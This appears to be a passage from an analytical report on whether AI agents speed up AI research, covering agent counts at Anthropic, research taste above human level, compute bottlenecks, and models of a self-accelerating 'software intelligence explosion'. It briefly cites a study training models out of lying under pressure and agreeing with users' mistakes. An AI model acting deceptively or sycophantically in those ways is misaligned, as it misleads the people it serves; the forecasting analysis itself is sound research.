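### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

AI companies now use far more agents than any of these experiments did. In September 2026, about 30,000 agents were reportedly working at once on Anthropic's main research platform. Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, the company reportedly found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

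These figures would be hard to reconcile if each agent were worth one researcher. If a laboratory with 300 researchers added 30,000 equally good ones and enough chips for all of them, its research effort would rise 2.5-fold even with a parallelisation exponent λ of only 0.2. Either the typical agent contributes much less than a researcher, or something else is limiting the work.

The bottleneck may be the work that people still do. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. If agents do half of the work 30 times as fast and people do the other half at the old speed, the whole project takes 1/2 + 1/60 of the original time, so it goes only 1.94 times as fast. After that, more agents or better ones would barely help, unless people trusted the better ones enough to review less. Chips may also be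 a bottleneck, since running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments.

The finding is also compatible with a large effect, since an acceleration of 80 percent would be very valuable but less than twofold. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without the agents, and a count of agents doesn't separate those doing research from those running routine tests. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, so outsiders have to rely on evidence from companies that also sell the models.

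The company's models improved while the number of agents grew, so even an accurate measure of acceleration would not separate the effect of better models from the effect of more agents. A laboratory could separate them by randomly assigning each project to either the newest model or a larger number of agents running on an older model that needs less compute, with the same number of chips for each project.

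## Whether quality keeps paying above the best human

Studies of human researchers can only show what quality is worth up to the level of the best person in the sample. AI systems may go further, so forecasts have to extrapolate. The argument that quality would keep paying has four premises:

1. Research ability is a scale that continues past the best human.
2. The human range is a small part of that scale.
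3. Each further step along the scale multiplies what an experiment yields.
4. AI systems move along the scale as their effective compute grows.

Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only 41 percent.

### Room above the best human

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Pablo and Leo explain in *Quality superintelligence*, a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but thinks much better. Bostrom distinguishes it from superintelligence that comes from speed or from many minds working together, so it corresponds to better copies, not faster or more numerous ones. He suggests that machines could have mental talents that no human has.

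Some readers object that the definition is circular because "much more intelligent" doesn't say at what. Researcher quality, q, is a reasonable answer for research.

Another objection is that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation, so no machine could have an idea that is out of our reach. Yudkowsky replies in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that someone unable to learn linear algebra could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra. The objection also assumes unlimited time, whereas q holds time fixed.

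The claim that humans have already crossed the thresholds that matter is harder to answer. People can pass on complex knowledge and chimpanzees can't, which may explain most of the difference in what the two species have achieved. If so, a mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees might have a much smaller advantage over us than we have over them, because we already accumulate knowledge.

Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely over this threshold, since they can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another and AI systems could. But he concedes that the first small step in sharing knowledge could bring most of the benefit, and that records of past growth can hardly settle the question. He mainly finds it implausible that such a young species has already passed every important threshold.

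### How small the human range is

The evidence for the second premise is that small differences between brains go with large differences in achievement. Von Neumann's brain was evidently not twice the average size, yet he achieved far more than twice as much as the average person. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy.

Yudkowsky also argues that evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns. It took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer.

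That comparison could mislead if natural selection came to act much more strongly on intelligence. Yudkowsky replies with a standard result in genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance and takes about 875 generations. A 0.3 percent advantage has a 0.6 percent chance and takes ten times as long. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen that far, evolution would have nearly stopped.

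This is a good argument about reproductive fitness, but fitness is different from research ability. For example, a slightly cleverer person might have had many more children because partners preferred her, whereas an AI system gets no such advantage from being slightly better at research. The economist Robin Hanson also thinks humans pulled ahead of other primates because their brains were just different enough to let culture accumulate, which is the same as the threshold argument.

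Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar case from differences among researchers. He thinks the best may have ten times the research taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and experience are almost the same. He argues that if there were trillions of times as many people, some would have at least ten times the taste of today's best, and that machines could differ from us more than people differ from each other.

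The tenfold gap is generous, since Kokotajlo's own AI Futures Model puts researchers at the 99.9th percentile at only about 2.2 times the level of those at the 90th. Luck and resources also inflate differences in achievement, so we can't infer from von Neumann's record how much better his judgement was.

How far the scale extends also depends on the shape of the distribution of research taste. Suppose a field grew from 10,000 researchers to a trillion times as many. Under the AI Futures Model's lognormal distribution, the best researcher would then have about seven times the taste of the best of the original 10,000. If taste instead followed a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−3), the best researcher would have 10,000 times the taste of the best of the original group. Nobody has enough data on exceptional researchers to rule out either distribution.

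### From 3.7-fold to 50-fold

In the AI Futures Model, a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median research taste. The model extends the same rule to AI systems, so each further 3.1 standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7 again. An AI system 9.3 standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7).

The multiplication matters a great deal. Each step could instead add the same amount of taste:

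| Standard deviations above the median | Taste, if each step multiplies | Taste, if each step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (90th percentile) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 3.1 (99.9th percentile) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 13 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 45 | 8.9 |

The table gives 45 instead of 50 because it uses 3.1 without rounding it down to 3. The two rules give nearly the same results for people but differ by a factor of five at nine standard deviations.

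Thomas Kwa of METR doubts the extrapolation. He says he has no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. Eli Lifland, another of the model's developers, replied that the model includes limits on taste, so the gains from better taste eventually fall below what simple multiplication would give. He considers multiplication a good approximation around the human range.

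Lifland also points to the developers' survey of 12 people. Its answers can be used to compare how fast taste grows per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with how fast it grows from the median to the top. The ratio of the first rate to the second should be 1 if each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, and about 0.7 if each adds the same amount. The median answer implied a ratio of 1.01 for a field of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a field of 100, which weakly favours multiplication within the human range. Above that range, the forecast depends on where the limit lies, which can't be learned from a survey of people.

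In the earlier example of 1,000 experiments, perfect judgement gave fewer than five times as many useful results as judgement with a ρ of 0.3, so a 50-fold gain would also require better ideas and more learning from each experiment.

### Taste that goes stale

Kokotajlo thinks enough research taste could nearly replace new experiments, because a sufficiently able researcher would infer how to build the next design from experiments others have already done.

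The main objection is that taste itself comes from experiments. Researchers learn which ideas tend to work by seeing many succeed and fail, and these lessons become less reliable as the field moves on. A rule of thumb about small models may be wrong for models a thousand times as large. If two training methods perform equally well at every size anyone has tried, researchers can't tell from past results which will do better at the next size.

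Suppose a laboratory learns 40 useful lessons a year and a fifth of its lessons go out of date each year. It will settle at 200 current lessons, because it then loses 40 a year. If progress doubles in speed and two fifths go out of date each year, it has to learn 80 a year to keep 200 current. Faster progress therefore increases the need for new evidence, even if each experiment yields more lessons.

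Every copy of an AI system can learn from every other copy's experiments, and a developer can train a model on the results of tens of thousands of experiments, more than any person could study. Some principles, such as testing an idea at two sizes before trusting it, also stay useful for a long time. The system that Wen and colleagues trained on older papers still did well on newer ones, so what it learned remained useful over that period. But the newer papers came from the same kind of research as the older ones, and judging a training run of unprecedented size could be quite different.

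Experiments could therefore become much more productive while remaining necessary. The size of the gain depends on how quickly research taste goes out of date, which nobody has measured.

### How fast AI systems climb

In the AI Futures Model, an AI system's position on the human scale rises with the logarithm of effective compute, E:

standard deviations above the human median = a + b · log₁₀(E)

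Here a sets the starting point and b is the number of standard deviations gained when effective compute grows tenfold. At b = 1, a system that starts at the 99.9th percentile needs about 800,000 times as much effective compute to reach nine standard deviations. At b = 3, it needs only about 90 times as much. The taste slope m, the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute, is about 0.18 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

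These values of b are illustrative. Newer models propose better next steps in Anthropic's test of research sessions, but this kind of test can't measure how many human standard deviations they gained.

Hanson's main objection is that intelligence is an average over many tasks, each of which uses many separate mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He doesn't deny that machines will eventually do nearly every mental task better than people. In an exchange that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes, Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI programming as anyone else.

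Yudkowsky replied with a finding from evolutionary biology that the sizes of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution. In such a distribution, most improvements are small, but the largest fifth account for about half of the total gain. If improvements in AI were distributed similarly, both men would be partly right.

Hanson was arguing against a "local" intelligence explosion. In his description, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), one small team finds a big innovation and its AI soon becomes better at key tasks than the rest of the world put together. A steady rise in researcher quality across the whole industry doesn't require such a sudden jump. His objection still matters for the trade-off between quality and quantity, because many agents can work on many small improvements at once.

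The objection is weaker in one respect for large language models, because a single training run makes a model better at many tasks, though not equally. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents could solve almost every technical problem but still drew poor conclusions from their results. Growth in effective compute could therefore keep raising coding ability while research taste lagged behind.

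### Automated researchers against 28 people

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared AI agents with experienced researchers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method could use one chip for about half an hour and was then scored on public benchmarks.

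The human ideas came from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while human researchers had submitted only about four ideas per problem. If the quality of all the ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four only 1.0, so the agents would usually have won even if their ideas were no better on average. The agents could also learn from their scores, while the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

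Another part of the study is more informative about taste. Thirty runs began with a human idea and 30 with a direction that the agents chose. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents seem to have chosen starting points about as well as the researchers did. Alternatively, the starting point may hardly matter when each attempt takes so few resources, because agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. The agents' choices were not especially original. For the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98 percent of the methods used the same basic approach, which came from earlier research.

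In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 percent on an automated behaviour audit. This was close to, but below, the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

The strongest evidence of ability above the human level comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems.

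International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claimed results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central problem in theoretical computer science) and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the results.

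Errors turned up almost immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are 2.4 percent of the total, but that is a minimum, since nobody could read more than 700 papers closely in a day.

Formal proofs in Lean provide a much better check. Techno-Science reports that about 42 percent of the main results have one, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts. The figures roughly agree if each of the 372 groups has one main result, because 42 percent of 372 is 156. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not that the result is new or important.

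If most of the proofs hold up, the model solved problems that people had left open for decades. That would support the first premise, at least for problems that someone else has posed. It would be weaker evidence of how much better than people the model is, because we don't know how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem, or how many would have succeeded with more time.

The Erdős problem that an OpenAI model settled in May 2026 suggests that the distance may sometimes be small. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the proof brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. The model's advantage may have been that it knew more branches of mathematics than most specialists do. Such breadth is part of quality, but it could bring a large gain once and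 much less afterwards.

### Why mathematics may not represent AI research

The third premise concerns how much a better researcher learns from each experiment, so proofs that need no experiments aren't evidence for or against it. A mathematician can usually test a better idea by thinking, but an AI researcher often has to train a model and may have to wait for chips.

Mathematical knowledge also doesn't go stale, because a correct theorem stays true, and it has none of the noise of experimental results.

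Models are also easier to train in mathematics than in AI research, because they can practise on an almost unlimited number of problems whose solutions a computer can check. There have been few very large AI training runs to learn from, and companies keep many of the details secret. OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts don't show whether the model can choose a good research question.

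Some AI research, such as making code run faster on a given chip, resembles mathematics. AI systems may surpass the best people at such work well before they surpass them at deciding which training run should use most of a laboratory's chips for months.

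## What researcher quality adds to the feedback from AI to AI research

Nobody has measured how fast AI systems are improving as researchers, but we can work out how fast they would have to improve to change the forecast. Suppose AI systems do all the AI research at a lab that buys no more chips. Each gain in software efficiency then lets the lab run more copies of these systems, better copies, or some of both, and those copies find the next gain.

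### How fast quality has to rise

In the standard equation, the growth rate of S is proportional to N^λ · S^(−β). If the number of copies, N, grows in proportion to S, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), so progress speeds up when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1.

Now suppose that researcher quality, q, grows as S^m, so that it doubles m times whenever S doubles once. With fixed hardware, effective compute grows exactly as fast as S, so m is the taste slope if q stands for research taste. Progress speeds up when:

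λ + m > β, with quality outside the parallelisation exponent

λ(1 + m) > β, with quality inside it

Both conditions follow from the standard equation, but they were derived for this report and are not published results. The table applies them to a laboratory with illustrative values of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7. These give r = 0.71, so progress would slow over time if the copies never got better.

| m | Change in growth rate when S doubles, quality outside | Same, quality inside |
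|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13% | −13% |
| 0.2 | none | −7% |
| 0.4 | +15% | none |
| 0.6 | +32% | +7% |

With quality inside the exponent, the condition is equivalent to m > 1/r − 1, so an estimate of r is enough to find the threshold. With quality outside, the condition is m > β − λ, so both exponents have to be estimated. For example, an r of 0.71 could come from λ = 0.25 and β = 0.35, where m only has to exceed 0.1, or from λ = 1 and β = 1.4, where m has to exceed 0.4. Because historical data barely constrain λ, even a perfect estimate of r would leave the required m very uncertain.

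### Paying for more copies and better ones

These conditions assume that each doubling of S both doubles the number of copies and improves them, which may count the same gain twice.

Suppose a discovery halves the computation needed to train and to run a model of a given ability. The laboratory can keep the same ability and run twice as many copies. Or it can use as much computation for training as before and get a better model, one that would previously have taken twice as much computation to train. By a common rule of thumb, a model trained with twice the computation is about 1.4 times as large and takes 1.4 times as much computation to run. The discovery halves that to 0.7 times what the old model needed, so the same chips can run about 1.4 times as many copies of the better model.

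One gain can therefore provide better copies and some extra ones, but not twice as many better ones. N grows only as the square root of S, and the condition with quality outside becomes λ/2 + m > β. In the example, m must now exceed 0.45 instead of 0.2. Training a better model speeds up research more than running extra copies of the old one if m exceeds λ/2, which is 0.25 here.

If the discovery reduces the compute needed to train a model but not to run it, the laboratory can run fewer copies of the larger model than it could of the previous one. Forethought estimates that training efficiency and running efficiency have both doubled about every six months, which supports the assumption that they improve together. But it got that figure by choosing a value midway between a rough estimate for each.

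### Counting quality as extra workers

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) has no separate term for quality. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the December 2025 version of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting model, Davidson and Houlden start from trends in efficiency, raise the estimates to allow for gains in capability, and convert everything into an equivalent number of parallel workers. Forethought defines progress similarly, counting a capability gain as one doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would.

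Converting quality into an equivalent number of workers gives the same answer as a separate term for quality, provided the conversion rate is right. Multiplying quality by some factor outside the exponent λ has the same effect as multiplying the number of workers by that factor raised to the power 1/λ. Quality that grows as S^m is therefore equivalent to a further S^(m/λ)-fold increase in workers. Raising that increase to the power λ gives S^m, so the total exponent on S is again λ + m.

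The AI Futures Project considers parallel workers a much less natural unit than research taste. Converting better researchers into a number of ordinary ones also fails when no number of ordinary researchers would be enough, as with the ideas out of reach in the apple-picking model. The advantage of the conversion is that it can use historical trends in efficiency, whereas there is no comparable record of research taste.

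### Taste as the main driver

In the AI Futures Model, research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Once AI systems do all the coding and the number of chips is fixed, extra copies of those systems add less and less throughput, so the contribution of λ shrinks towards zero. Taste alone then speeds up progress only if m is greater than β. The developers call this taste-driven acceleration a "taste-only singularity".

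With taste alone, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β), so each doubling of S takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the last. The developers instead track how long it takes for the speed-up of research to double, which in this case means how long it takes for taste to double. Taste doubles once for every 1/m doublings of S, so the ratio between one doubling time and the last is:

2^((β−m)/m) = 2^(β/m − 1)

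The AI Futures Project calculates its median case as 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, which matches the formula if β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each doubling of taste therefore takes about 20 percent longer than the last. Taste doubles once for every four doublings of software efficiency, so each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 5 percent longer than the last.

These are Lifland's parameter values, and they are uncertain. Successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of his simulations. In 17 percent, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is at least as fast as in the developers' earlier *AI 2027* forecast.

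Being just above or just below the threshold makes little difference at first. If the first doubling of taste takes six months, five doublings take 45 months when each takes 20 percent longer than the last, 30 months when all take the same time, and 17 months when each takes 30 percent less time than the last. These figures leave out new chips, better coding and any limit on how good taste can get.

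The result also depends on how much human researchers differ, because the model measures AI systems' gains in human standard deviations of taste. The table varies the ratio that expresses this difference and keeps everything else at its median-case value.

| Taste at the 99.9th percentile, relative to the median | m | Length of each doubling of taste, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
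| 3.7 (the model's value) | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 5.3 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.8 |

If the best researchers had a little over five times the median taste instead of 3.7 times, taste alone would be enough for progress to speed up. The evidence on human researchers is far too weak to distinguish between these two values.

The rate at which AI systems move up the human scale is no better known. The developers estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, and they think this estimate explains most of the difference between their forecast and the faster one in *AI 2027*. But fast progress on tasks with clear scores may be a poor guide to progress at choosing experiments.

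AI research could also become much faster without superhuman taste if the supply of chips keeps growing. In Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR, which leaves out superhuman taste, research is never fully automated, but its output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. Kwa says superhuman taste could make progress after full automation faster than his model predicts.

### The compute objection

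Even a superb workforce can't run experiments without chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by one of the people behind Forethought's report, expresses this objection with a standard formula from economics:

speed = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 at today's level. The parameter ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, so a shortage of one limits the benefit of adding more of the other. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and research approaches 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed. With ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make research at most 32 times as fast.

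| Research labour, with compute fixed | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 32 | unlimited |

The limit is very sensitive to ρ. It is about 6 at ρ = −0.4, which is close to an estimate for American manufacturing, and about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1. Kwa assumes a ρ of 0 in his model for METR, and argues that this hardly affects his results because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models.

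The essay replies that economists estimated ρ from changes in the number of workers, not in their ability. The ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold in their data, so the estimates are a weak guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase. An able researcher can also get more from the same chips by designing better experiments, running them at a smaller scale or stopping them early.

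If quality multiplies what each experiment yields, it belongs outside the formula, and the limit becomes 32·q. Doubling taste would then raise the limit from 32 to 64. The AI Futures Model treats taste this way, so in that model taste can still speed up progress after extra coders have stopped helping. But if better researchers only count as more labour, they are part of L, and the limit stays at 32 however able they become. This disagreement is much like the one about whether quality belongs inside or outside the exponent λ.

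Even with a fixed limit, software could improve a great deal. Suppose a laboratory reaches 32 times its present speed and ideas then get harder to find at the AI Futures Model's median rate, with β = 0.315. The laboratory would return to its present speed after about 16 doublings of S, which would make its software about 60,000 times as efficient. If taste also kept rising with m = 0.248, the return to present speed would take about 75 doublings, and progress would presumably reach physical limits long before then. Rising quality can therefore matter a lot even when m is below β.

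Better algorithms also ease the shortage of compute by letting the same chips run more experiments. One objection is that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs matter, and that their number stays fixed. The essay points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. This is a good reply, but the number of researchers and total compute grew during the same period, which could have hidden a slowdown.

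The figure of 32 also depends on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important at today's levels. A commenter on the essay imagines a laboratory with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the speed of a typical employee. If we set K and L to 1 for that laboratory and use ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that no workforce could go more than about six times as fast as Bob. Real laboratories are evidently much faster than that, so either ρ is closer to zero or the formula doesn't hold over such a wide range.

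The essay concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware. This probability is the author's personal judgement, not an estimate from data on AI research.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the feedback without deciding exactly how labour and compute combine. They multiply three quantities:

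strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability

Each quantity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by one percent. If their product is greater than 1, progress can keep speeding up without any growth in the number of people or chips. The first quantity is r, but with compute counted as a research input alongside people.

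The available data leave even r uncertain by about a factor of two. Estimates of software efficiency growth range from threefold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. If researchers account for a third of spending and their number grows 2.5-fold a year, while compute accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, research input grows about threefold a year. That gives an r of 1.0 at the low end of the efficiency estimates and 2.1 at the high end.

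Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback sustains itself only if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is about 9 percent, around 60 percent of what is needed. They also see ample evidence that the effect has been growing lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

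The 9 percent comes from AI engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI had sped up their work. If engineers at AI companies do the same, the feedback is weaker than their reports suggest.

By Cunningham and colleagues' tentative figures, one extra index point makes each AI copy count for 16 to 35 percent more labour. If AI labour replaced all human researchers but kept their one-third share of research spending, a rough calculation suggests that each extra point would raise research productivity by only about 5 to 10 percent. To reach 15 percent, AI labour would have to account for at least about half of research spending, or better models would also have to make experiments more productive.

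The feedback could also be strong at first and then weaken, if AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose two parts each take one unit of computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.1, and even unlimited progress on that part can't bring the total below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less with new architectures.

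### How to measure m

Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would help measure the feedback as a whole, but they would not separate the effect of better copies from that of more copies.

A laboratory could measure m more directly by giving an older and a newer model the same starting code, number of copies and chips for experiments, then comparing how much each improved overall software efficiency. Suppose the newer model had eight times the effective compute and achieved 1.5 times as much improvement. Effective compute has doubled three times and research quality has doubled 0.58 times, so m is about 0.2. For m to exceed the AI Futures Model's β of 0.315, the newer model would have to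 achieve more than about 1.9 times as much improvement as the older one.

The test would need many repetitions to estimate m precisely. If the laboratory could only say that the newer model achieved between 1.3 and 1.8 times as much, m could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.28. The laboratory could also estimate λ by varying the number of copies. Repeating the test with each new generation would show whether m stays the same once models surpass the best human researchers.
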